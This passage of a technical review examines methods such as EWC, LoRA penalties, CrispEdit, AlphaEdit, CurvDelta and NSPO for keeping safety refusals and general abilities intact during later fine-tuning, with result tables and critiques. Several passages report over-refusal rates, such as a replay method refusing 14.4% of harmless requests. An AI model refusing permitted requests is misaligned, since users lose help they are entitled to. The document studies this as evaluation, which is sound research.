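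According to the derivation, λ should be N_A if L_B is a sum over examples, and N_A/N_B if the software averages over the N_B new examples, as it usually does. For a model with a trillion tokens of pretraining and a million tokens of safety data, treating each token as an example would make λ a million, which would put far too much trust in the Gaussian approximation. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, notes that with finite data Laplace's method tends to understate how uncertain the weights are, and describes λ as a way to control the approximation more.

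In practice, developers tune the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose 400 for their video-game experiments, but that number is hard to reuse because, as van de Ven points out, they don't explain how to compute the Fisher information.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, and then with another shuffle. Under ordinary training, the network quickly lost its ability to recognise the earlier versions. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced this forgetting but kept the network from learning the new version properly. With EWC, the network did well on both old and new versions. A replication with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), also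 found much less forgetting with EWC on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned the new ones slightly less well.

The second set of experiments used EWC to preserve performance on earlier Atari games. A single network played ten games in turn, and each game added at most one point to the total score, for play at human level or better. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Adding EWC let the network learn several games, though it did not perform as well as ten separate networks.

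To find the reason, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that was larger where the Fisher information was smaller did less harm than uniform noise, so the diagonal Fisher was a useful guide to importance. They then confined the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, but it did as much harm as the noise scaled by the inverse Fisher. They concluded that the estimate understated the importance of some weights. Without damping, EWC would let these weights move almost any distance without penalty.

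### More than two rounds of training

Language models go through several rounds of training, such as pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training and later specialisation. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, with one penalty centred on each. Huszár shows that this counts the first task twice, because the solution to the second task, θ_B, was already found with the first penalty applied. A single penalty centred on θ_B therefore protects both tasks.

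In a simple example, two tasks share one weight and both losses have curvature 1. The first task's loss is lowest at 0 and the second's at 1. Training on the second task with an EWC penalty centred on 0 moves the weight to 0.5, which also minimises the sum of the two losses. The correct penalty for a third task is therefore centred on 0.5 and has curvature 2. Two separate penalties, centred on 0 and 0.5, also have a total curvature of 2, but their sum is lowest at 0.25. Even if the third task's loss did not depend on this weight, training would move it towards the first task's solution and increase the second task's loss.

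Huszár's general formula keeps one penalty, centred on the most recent weights, and adds up the Fisher information from all earlier tasks:

L(θ) = L_C(θ) + ½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)².

The storage needed no longer grows with the number of tasks. Huszár also gives a version with separate penalties, which is useful for dropping one dataset's penalty and training on that dataset again. This version moves each penalty's centre to cancel the double counting. In the example, the second penalty's centre moves from 0.5 to 1.

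The bias may not show up in experiments, because tuning can hide it by giving later tasks a larger λ. A developer who adds safety training to an existing model can avoid the bias by centring the penalty on the current weights.

### EWC against replay and distillation

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested EWC on a language model alongside methods that use no curvature. The goal was to preserve safety during later training, in a scenario where a company lets customers fine-tune its model but wants it to keep refusing harmful requests.

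They first trained the base version of LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python coding tasks. They measured attack success by having a separate safety model judge the answers to harmful requests from three test sets.

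Besides EWC, they tried these methods:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation. It keeps the model's last hidden states on the customer's data close to those of the safety-aligned model, and needs no safety examples during fine-tuning.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some safety examples with the aligned model's logits, and penalises changes to those logits throughout training.
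- A-GEM also stores safety examples. When an update would raise the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part.
- Refresh Learning replays stored examples and adds a brief unlearning step, which it scales by the inverse Fisher information.
- MagMax merges the models from the two stages after training. For each weight it keeps whichever stage's change was larger.

The table gives attack success first and the score on the new task second, both in per cent:

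| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

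On mathematics, EWC's penalty looks too weak. The model learned the task almost as well as with plain fine-tuning, but still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. On code, the penalty looks too strong, since the model solved about 14 of the test's 164 problems instead of 34. EWC's mathematics score doesn't make up for this, because it beats DER's by only 9 problems out of 500, which is within sampling error.

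Alssum and colleagues report one EWC result per task, on one model, so each result reflects a single value of λ. A larger λ might have protected refusals better on mathematics. On code, tuning λ is unlikely to be enough to match A-GEM, which achieved an attack success rate of 0.4% with no loss of coding score. A smaller λ should restore EWC's coding score but let attack success rise above 8.7%. EWC performed poorly as they ran it, but the results are weaker evidence about penalties that use a better estimate of curvature.

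Replay with DER has an advantage over EWC's fixed penalty because it compares the model's current outputs on safety examples with the old ones throughout training, so its corrections grow as the outputs drift. EWC uses the safety data only once, before fine-tuning, and then relies on a quadratic approximation. Because confident refusals have small Fisher values, a λ large enough to protect them may also freeze weights that the new task needs.

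EWC was meant for cases where the old data are no longer available, but a company that aligned its own model still has its safety data and doesn't need to replay much of it. In a harder test where 10% of the mathematics data were harmful examples, DER kept attack success at 3.5% with 50 stored examples and at 2.3% with 250. EWC also needs reference data to measure the Fisher information. EWC's advantage would be clearer if a developer released the Fisher values with a model's weights but kept the data private.

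In the same test, the model trained with DER, a replay method whose stored examples were all refusals, refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. LwF refused only 3.0%, but its safety results call for caution. On all three tasks, its attack success rates are the same to the decimal with and without harmful examples in the data, which may be a reporting error. When the harmful share rose to 20%, its attack success rate on mathematics rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

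Refresh Learning, the other method in the comparison that uses Fisher information, had the lowest attack success on every task. But it also replays safety examples, and DER's results suggest that replay is enough to explain most of the protection.

### Applying a per-weight penalty to LoRA

With LoRA, a layer's weight matrix is W = W₀ + BC, where W₀ holds the frozen weights and B and C are small trainable matrices. For the 4,096 by 14,336 layer in the earlier example, rank-8 LoRA trains 147,456 numbers, about 400 times fewer than the layer has weights. EWC penalises changes to individual weights, and with LoRA this penalty could apply to either the entries of B and C or the entries of W.

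Penalising B and C takes little compute, but their Fisher information can be misleading. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. The gradient for C equals Bᵀ times the gradient for W, so both this gradient and C's Fisher information start at zero. EWC would then let C change freely, although C determines which inputs the update responds to. Depending on which weights Alssum and colleagues penalised, this may explain some of the weak protection on mathematics.

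If B and C have already been trained once, their Fisher values are no longer zero, but the penalty still doesn't match how joint changes affect the loss. Suppose B and C are single numbers, both equal to 1, and the loss has curvature 1 with respect to their product. Changing B to 2 and C to 0.5 doesn't change the product or the model's behaviour, yet the EWC penalty with λ = 1 is 0.625. Raising both from 1 to 1.1 increases the product by 0.21 and the loss by about 0.022, but the penalty is only 0.010.

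Penalising the entries of W avoids both problems. With the old model at BC = 0, the penalty is

(λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (BC)ᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the Fisher information of the corresponding entry of W. It requires 59 million Fisher values for this one layer, which uses up much of the memory that LoRA saves.

K-FAC could improve on this by including interactions between weights in the same layer. If A and S are its matrices for the layer's inputs and output gradients, the estimated rise in loss is ½ tr(BᵀSB · CACᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both BᵀSB and CACᵀ are 8 by 8, so the program doesn't have to form the full update, but it still has to store A and S.

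### Splitting a LoRA update with Fisher information

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, propose a method called AlignGuard-LoRA, which penalises directions instead of single weights. It is meant to protect safety during later training. The method computes an empirical Fisher matrix F, finds its m sharpest directions, and splits the LoRA update ΔW into two parts:

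ΔW_A = PΔW and ΔW_T = (I − P)ΔW,

where P is the projection onto the sharp directions. Das and colleagues call ΔW_A the alignment-critical part and ΔW_T the task-specific part. A penalty of λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖² limits movement in the sharp directions in proportion to their curvature. A second penalty stabilises ΔW_T, and two more discourage the parts from overlapping.

The weak point is the choice of reference data. Das and colleagues define F using the gradients of the new task's loss, not a loss on safety examples, so its sharpest directions are largely those in which ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights. To support this choice, they report that even small movements along these directions reduced refusals in their tests. But penalising the main directions of fine-tuning makes the whole update smaller, which would probably preserve refusals even if those directions had no special importance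 for safety. Comparing this penalty with a uniform one that allowed an update of the same size could show whether the choice of directions matters.

They tested the method on a Llama 3 model with a new benchmark of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts, and report that in the best case it cut the loss of safety by 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Their main ablation adds the penalties one at a time but measures only accuracy on the new tasks, so it can't show how much safety the Fisher penalty adds. The harmless prompts come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and few models would refuse them, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether the method makes a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

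Das and colleagues also measured the loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model on 12 kinds of text. This tests how well the model keeps its general ability during specialisation, not during safety training. They fitted a curve to predict how forgetting grows with the amount of data. On scientific papers, the curve's relative error fell from 0.48 with ordinary LoRA to 0.31 with their method. They count this as better retention, but a smaller error only means that the curve predicts forgetting more accurately, and the model could still forget just as much.

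The method has at least four settings to tune, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that its results are sensitive to them. They also acknowledge that safety and task performance may not separate into two sets of directions, for example in legal or medical work, where a useful answer can depend on the same judgement as a refusal.

### A penalty on activations in guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, tested a Fisher-weighted penalty on guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. The penalty is again meant to protect safety during later training. They describe EWC as incompatible with LoRA because LoRA freezes the original weights. That is too strong, since EWC can still penalise the changes LoRA makes to W, but they avoid the difficulty by penalising changes in activations instead.

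One method collects the activations of selected layers on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and finds 32 directions that capture the differences between the two sets of activations. During fine-tuning, it penalises movement of the activations along these directions. Every 20 steps, it also checks whether the task and penalty gradients conflict, and strengthens the penalty if they do.

The weight on each direction is supposed to be an estimate of Fisher information, but the formula is

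Fₖ = E[(uₖᵀh)²],

where h is the activation and uₖ is the direction. This measures how large the activations are along uₖ, and contains no gradient of the model's output. A direction can therefore receive a large weight even if moving along it would hardly affect the model's answers. The experiment tests a penalty on representations, and its results say little about loss curvature.

The most striking result came from Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, an IBM guard model, though the test had only 20 harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 17 of them (85%). After three passes through 2,000 ordinary instructions, it refused none without the penalty and 15 (75%) with it.

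About 190 small updates had apparently broken the unprotected model altogether, so the drop to zero may not have been a specific loss of safety. Hossain and colleagues describe the model's outputs as incoherent and off-topic, and none of them complied with the harmful requests. The penalty prevented this breakdown, which is valuable, but almost anything that kept the model working might have restored its refusals. Hossain and colleagues do not compare their weights with equal weights on all 32 directions, or report how well the protected model learned the new task.

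Refusal rate is also an awkward measure for a guard model, whose job is to classify requests. LlamaGuard-3-8B refused only 5% of the harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, and 90% of its outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. Its refusal rate rose to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 25% with the penalty.

A larger test on WildGuard, another guard model, gives better evidence. Over four sets of harmful requests, attack success was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. In the physical harm category, however, attack success rose from zero to 10% with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues blame this on the small set of reference prompts, which covered that category poorly.

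### Protecting general behaviour during safety training

Earlier work also used penalties to reduce the alignment tax, though not always with curvature. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested ways to preserve OpenLLaMA-3B's general language abilities during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Techniques that reduced forgetting often also reduced the gains from RLHF. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off, and a refined version used different proportions for different layers.

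The second-order estimate helps explain why averaging works. If the full update d causes estimated damage of ½dᵀHd, keeping a fraction α of the update multiplies that damage by α². If the alignment objective is also quadratic along the path and reaches its best value at the end of training, the fraction of the gain that remains is 1 − (1 − α)². Going halfway would then keep 75% of the gain with 25% of the damage. Averaging needs reference data only to choose α, so it is a hard baseline to beat for any method that has to estimate curvature.

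*Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses EWC itself in robot navigation. It adapts OmniVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and goals into movements. In the first stage of training, the model learned to give people more room than objects. In the second, it learned to slow down or stop before a collision. During this second stage, EWC protected the first-stage behaviour and ordinary driving in safe situations. Keeping a distance from people is partly a safety behaviour too, so this is only an approximate example of protecting general ability during safety training.

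Wang and colleagues first measured the Fisher information on video frames in which the robot was in no danger. They later added a penalty based on pairs of images that were identical except that an object replaced the person. The test used 4,902 recorded frames, and the original model came too close to an obstacle in 2,460 of them. The table shows results after both stages, where accuracy measures how well the model distinguishes people from objects in matched scenes:

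| Protection during the second stage | Near-collisions | Person–object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,593 | 74% |
| EWC on safe frames | 671 | 87% |
| EWC on safe frames, with middle layers frozen | 374 | 84% |
| The same, plus EWC on image pairs | 334 | 93% |

EWC improved both the protected behaviour and the safety result, rather than trading one for the other. Unprotected training seems to have damaged normal driving and so caused new collisions. Of the frames in which the original model was safe, 25.2% became near-collisions without EWC, against 3.6% with the full method. Freezing the layers may account for part of that difference, because the total for the run without EWC, 1,590, almost matches the total for the run with no protection. The first two rows of the table are a cleaner test of EWC.

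The model's design also mattered. All four versions in the table have an extra connection that carries information about people from a middle layer to the part that chooses movements. In a version without that connection or any other protection, near-collisions fell to 326, but person–object accuracy fell to 41%.

This is encouraging evidence that a per-weight penalty can work with LoRA, at least when the LoRA matrices have already had a round of training. But the conditions were favourable, because Wang and colleagues had just taught the model the behaviour they wanted to protect. They therefore had suitable reference data, and the weights were already close to a minimum of the loss for that behaviour. A language model learns its general abilities from much broader text, often several rounds of training before safety fine-tuning begins.

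## Restricting updates to directions where the loss is flat

Projection rules out changes that would raise the reference loss, which penalties such as EWC's only discourage. Researchers developed several projection methods for model editing, which changes specific facts in a trained model without retraining it.

### Editing as constrained optimisation

Ikram and colleagues treat editing as a constrained optimisation problem. Their method, CrispEdit, looks for weights θ that

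minimise L_edit(θ) subject to D(θ, θ₀) ≤ ε.

Here L_edit is the loss on the new facts, D measures how far the model's outputs on the reference data differ from those of the original model, with weights θ₀, and ε is the most damage a developer will tolerate. Safety training has the same form, with a safety loss in place of L_edit.

A penalty is the usual way to approximate such a constraint, but its strength λ doesn't correspond to any particular ε. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who uses a penalty learns only after training how much damage the penalty allowed.

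With the second-order estimate, the constraint becomes ½dᵀGd ≤ ε, where d is the total change in the weights and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This allows larger moves in flatter directions. CrispEdit simplifies the constraint further by forbidding all movement in the sharpest directions and setting no limit in the others. Any sum of allowed updates is also allowed, so plain gradient descent can take many steps without moving in a forbidden direction.

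However, this simplification drops the limit ε on damage. If κ is the largest curvature among the allowed directions, the estimated damage is at most ½κ‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of the change. Projection limits κ but not ‖d‖, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer who uses projection therefore still has to measure the damage afterwards.

### How CrispEdit filters an update

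CrispEdit measures D with the Bregman divergence introduced earlier. For one prediction, with logits z₀ before editing and z afterwards, it is

ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀).

The last term removes the starting slope of the loss ℓ, so the original model does not need to have converged. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Raising that token's logit by 0.1 changes the loss by −0.0388, of which the slope contributes −0.0400 and the curvature +0.0012. The Bregman divergence includes only the curvature's contribution of 0.0012.

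The method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference data and compute the K-FAC matrices for each layer it will edit: A for the inputs and S for the output gradients.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, U_in and U_out. Each pair of an output eigenvector and an input eigenvector defines one direction, whose curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Add up the curvatures from the largest down until they reach a chosen share γ of the total, called the energy threshold. Forbid the directions counted so far by giving them a 0 in a mask M, and give all others a 1.
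4. During training, compute the gradient Q of the edit loss for each batch and rotate it into the eigenvectors: Q′ = U_outᵀ Q U_in.
5. Multiply Q′ by M entry by entry, which deletes the sharp components.
6. Rotate the result back, U_out(Q′ ⊙ M)U_inᵀ, and give it to the optimiser. Here ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication.

A developer runs the first three steps once and can reuse the results for later edits.

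A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the mask works. Suppose the eigenvalues of S are 10 and 0.1, and those of A are 5 and 0.01. The four directions have these curvatures:

| | Input eigenvalue 5 | Input eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output eigenvalue 10 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Output eigenvalue 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The total curvature is 50.601, and the sharpest direction accounts for 98.8% of it. A 90% threshold therefore blocks updates only along that direction, while a 99% threshold also blocks updates along the direction with curvature 0.5.

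Suppose the rotated gradient has 3 and 2 in its top row and 1 and 4 in its bottom row, and the step size is 0.1. Without the mask, the estimated rise in the reference loss is ½(50 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.001 × 0.4²) = 2.25. The 90% mask replaces the 3 with a zero and reduces the estimate to 0.005. The step keeps 70% of its first-order effect on the edit loss, because that effect is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which falls from 30 to 21.

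### Constraints that use activations alone

Two earlier methods find their allowed directions from a layer's inputs, without any gradients of the reference loss. *AlphaEdit* (2024) treats a layer as a memory that turns keys, which are its input activations, into values, which are its outputs. It collects the keys of the knowledge to preserve in a matrix K₀ and requires every change Δ to the layer's weights to satisfy

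ΔK₀ = 0.

AlphaEdit restricts each change Δ to a layer's weights W so that ΔK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys to preserve. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns the same values as before for those keys. AlphaEdit calculates each batch of edits with a formula instead of gradient descent. Adam-NSCL, a method for learning tasks in sequence, applies the same kind of restriction to the gradients of ordinary training.

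Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every change activation methods allow also has zero curvature. If a change leaves the layer's output the same on every reference input, the rest of the network receives the same input as before, so the model's predictions don't change and the reference loss has no curvature in that direction. The reverse doesn't hold, because a change can alter the layer's output without changing the model's predictions. Curvature methods allow such a change, but activation methods rule it out because they use only the K-FAC factor A and leave out S.

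In the small layer above, an activation method that treats 0.01 as zero allows updates along the two directions in the right-hand column. It forbids updates along the direction with curvature 0.5 because that direction responds to a common input, whereas CrispEdit's 90% mask allows them.

When ΔK₀ is exactly zero, the activation constraint keeps the layer's outputs on the reference data the same, however large the change is. The proof doesn't show this advantage over zero curvature, which guarantees the same outputs only near the starting weights because it relies on a quadratic approximation.

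In practice, ΔK₀ is rarely exactly zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs can have at most 4,096 independent keys, and a few dozen pages of text may supply that many. If they do, only a zero change makes ΔK₀ exactly zero, so these methods also have to treat small eigenvalues as zero. This makes the protection approximate and weakens the proof's conclusion. If the output eigenvalue in the example were 10,000 instead of 10, the activation method would still allow the direction it forms with the input eigenvalue of 0.01, even though that direction would have a curvature of 100.

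*BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit changed the layer's outputs for preserved keys in Llama3-8B. The changes should have been zero, but they grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded those of MEMIT, an older method with no projection. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the approximate null space, the set of changes AlphaEdit treats as harmless.

### Results on 3,000 factual edits

In their main experiment, Ikram and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct while protecting its general abilities. They changed 3,000 answers from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and used Wikipedia text as reference data. The edited model generated its answers freely, and another language model judged them. In the table, edit success is the share of new answers the model gave correctly when prompted in a question-and-answer format. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and IFEval tests whether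 a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Method | Edit success | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 69.3 | 5 min |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 22 min |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 39.5 | 29.6 | 69.2 | 29 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 52.7 | 7 h 19 min |
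| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 4 min |

CrispEdit's GSM8K score of 76.0 is not a real improvement over 73.5, because each general benchmark used 200 questions and the two scores differ by only five. AlphaEdit's drop from 73.5 to 45.5 amounts to 56 questions, far more than chance would explain.

Plain fine-tuning, which can move the parameters in any direction, learned the new answers as well as CrispEdit did but produced fewer of them when generating freely. When Ikram and colleagues supplied the start of each correct answer and tested only the next token, both methods scored 99.1%. Without that help, the fine-tuned model often got stuck, for example repeating "endangered species" over and over. Some of CrispEdit's lead in edit success therefore comes from keeping the model fluent.

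Fine-tuning a single layer, selected by tuning, preserved general abilities as well as CrispEdit did, so the use of curvature may not be the only reason CrispEdit preserved them. The single-layer method learned fewer edits, though, and the gap widened with 10,000 edits, where CrispEdit's edit success was 77.4% and the single-layer method's was 53.5%. At that scale, AlphaEdit's edit success was 0.3% and its GSM8K score was zero.

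CrispEdit protected a smaller model less well. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, its GSM8K score was unchanged at about 58%, but its IFEval score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%. Fine-tuning one layer reduced IFEval only to 42.0%, but its edit success was 71.4%, compared with 77.8% for CrispEdit.

Ikram and colleagues name the removal of unsafe behaviour as a possible use of editing, but all these edits were to facts. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test refusals or harmful requests. The nearest benchmark is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. These results are therefore evidence that projection can protect general abilities during factual editing, which differs a lot from safety training.

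### The threshold and the reference data

Much of CrispEdit's lead over AlphaEdit in edit success depends on the threshold. Ikram and colleagues used 70% for ZsRE and 90% for their other two datasets. With 90% on ZsRE, CrispEdit's edit success was 71.2%, only about one point above AlphaEdit's, although its GSM8K score of 73.0% was still far higher than AlphaEdit's. Raising the threshold to 99% cut edit success to 37.8% without improving general abilities.

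They describe general abilities as reasonably well preserved at thresholds as low as 50%, but this is true for only two of the three datasets. On the third, CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones, a 50% threshold lowered GSM8K to 43.5% and IFEval to 50.4%, while a 60% threshold kept GSM8K at 75.0%. A developer can't know in advance which threshold will cause such a drop, because the threshold limits only curvature, and the damage also depends on how far training moves the weights.

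CrispEdit needs few reference samples to protect general abilities, but their number also affects how well it learns the edits. At a fixed 90% threshold, edit success rose from 53.6% with 10 samples to 78.4% with 500, then fell to 69.9% with 100,000. It probably fell because varied text spreads the curvature over more directions, so protecting 90% of the total curvature rules out more of them.

The choice of benchmark also matters. MMLU scores stayed between 69.1% and 69.5% at every sample size, and the score was 69.3% with no projection. MMLU is multiple choice, so its scores didn't reflect damage that was obvious when the model had to write its own answers.

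### Adding edits over time

CrispEdit's sequential version protects earlier edits as new ones arrive. After each group of edits, it computes K-FAC matrices on that group, averages them into the stored A and S, and derives a new mask for the next group. The stored matrices summarise all earlier edits, so a developer doesn't have to keep the data, which helps when the data are private.

The average is a further approximation, because K-FAC then pairs inputs from one group with output gradients from another, and the new mask may block directions that matter to neither group. On ZsRE, the sequential version kept GSM8K accuracy at 74.0% with edit success close to AlphaEdit's, but it took 44 minutes instead of four.

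Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how long AlphaEdit's protection lasts and included a safety benchmark. They reproduced the original editing scores for 2,000 edits on three models. At 5,000 edits, the success rate had fallen to about 49% on all three and on a smaller Llama model. Their measure counts an edit as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so 49% is roughly what guessing would achieve.

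The safety benchmark was XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. Llama3-8B's score was stable up to about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. This experiment shows how later factual editing affects safety when the method protects only facts. The damage extended beyond safety, as the model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also failed to make reliable edits in two newer models, Gemma2-2B and Phi3-3.8B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the failure in Gemma comes from an extra normalisation step after the edited layer, which they argue invalidates the projection. Normalisation would disrupt the calculation of the edit, but the projection would still protect preserved keys, because if the layer's output for a key doesn't change, the normalised output doesn't change either.

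### Keeping the optimiser inside the allowed directions

Ikram and colleagues passed their filtered gradients to Adam, which undoes part of the filtering. Adam divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, which changes the step's direction. Suppose the allowed direction moves two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and the forbidden direction is perpendicular to it. The filtered gradient is (2, 1), but Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so a tenth of the step's squared length lies in the forbidden direction.

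CurvDelta, the method of Xiao and colleagues, avoids this by building the projection into the model. It writes each edited weight matrix as

W = W₀ + P_out δ P_in,

where W₀ is frozen, δ is trainable, and P_out and P_in remove the sharpest eigenvectors of K-FAC's two matrices. Adam can change δ in any way, but the change that reaches the model always lies in the allowed directions. A version called CurvLoRA replaces δ with the product of two small matrices, as in LoRA.

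Projecting the two sides separately saves memory, but it rules out more update directions than CrispEdit's mask does. In the small layer above, a 90% threshold on each side removes the output eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 and the input eigenvector with eigenvalue 5. This leaves only the direction with curvature 0.001, whereas CrispEdit allows three of the four. Xiao and colleagues argue that large layers have enough flat directions that this doesn't matter much.

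They tested how well the methods protect general knowledge while a model learns mathematics or coding. The reference data were 256 samples of web text. The table gives the average score on the new task first and on three knowledge tests second, all for the base version of Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 / 45.6 | 15.9 / 45.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.0 / 31.7 | 38.5 / 40.4 |
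| Replay of reference text | 36.6 / 42.5 | 40.3 / 40.8 |
| LoRA | 34.2 / 32.3 | 38.2 / 44.0 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 / 36.9 | 39.3 / 40.3 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 44.4 |
| CurvLoRA | 33.3 / 44.7 | 38.9 / 43.5 |

CurvDelta protected knowledge better than CrispEdit in both cases. It had the best overall results on code, but simple replay beat it on both measures on mathematics. On a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, mathematics training cut the knowledge score from 24.2 to 14.4 with replay, but only to 22.9 with CurvDelta. CurvLoRA helped a lot on mathematics and made almost no difference on code, where ordinary LoRA had caused little damage.

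Two further tests used unlearning, which removes selected knowledge while protecting the rest. In one, Xiao and colleagues replaced the flat directions with the same number of random or sharp ones. The model then forgot less of the selected knowledge, and at the highest learning rate it also lost more of its other abilities. The benefit therefore depends on which directions the method allows as well as how many. In the other test, they kept the same directions but filtered the gradients before Adam instead of building the projection into the model. The model forgot less of the selected knowledge and retained less of the rest, which supports their explanation of CrispEdit's weakness.

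### Projection during safety training

Niu and colleagues apply projection to safety training itself with null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO). The method protects general abilities, but it uses activations to determine the allowed directions, as AlphaEdit does.

The training is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-4-12B, gives each one a reward. GRPO compares every reward with the group's average, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Before training starts, NSPO runs the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and collects the inputs K to each layer. It computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and keeps those with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix Û. At every training step it replaces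 a layer's gradient ∇J with

∇J · ÛÛᵀ.

NSPO removes the parts of the gradient that respond to inputs common in general tasks. It also drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities, because that penalty pulls the model back towards its less safe behaviour.

Niu and colleagues trained on 11,000 prompts, 40% of a publicly available safety dataset. The table compares NSPO with the DPO training described earlier and with BFPO, a preference method that used both safety and general data. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench scores are attack success rates, so lower is better. AlpacaEval gives the model ordinary instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

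| Model and method | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.2 | 7.5 | 75.4 | 63.8 | 96.2 |
| with DPO | 14.8 | 5.7 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 93.6 |
| with BFPO | 29.7 | 4.2 | 78.3 | 64.0 | 97.2 |
| with NSPO | 16.8 | 0.2 | 76.4 | 63.6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.9 | 13.8 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 94.4 |
| with DPO | 40.9 | 18.3 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 94.5 |
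| with BFPO | 34.3 | 11.3 | 83.9 | 71.7 | 95.2 |
| with NSPO | 19.5 | 0.5 | 82.0 | 71.7 | 94.3 |

NSPO made both models much safer and left their mathematics and knowledge scores almost unchanged. But NSPO also differs from DPO in its training algorithm and data, so the table doesn't isolate the projection's effect. In a separate comparison that does, GRPO with neither the projection nor the usual penalty improved safety but clearly damaged general abilities. Adding the penalty prevented most of that damage but lost much of the safety gain, while adding the projection preserved both the safety gain and general abilities.

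The projection also slowed training less than the penalty did. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds with the projection, 108 with the penalty and 81 with neither.

The main omission in the evaluation is a direct test for false refusals. All seven safety benchmarks count harmful answers, so a model could do well on them by refusing too much. AlpacaEval is the only general benchmark that might reveal this, and Llama's score on it fell by three points. The reference data contained no harmless requests that sound harmful, so nothing in the projection specifically protected the model's tendency to answer them.

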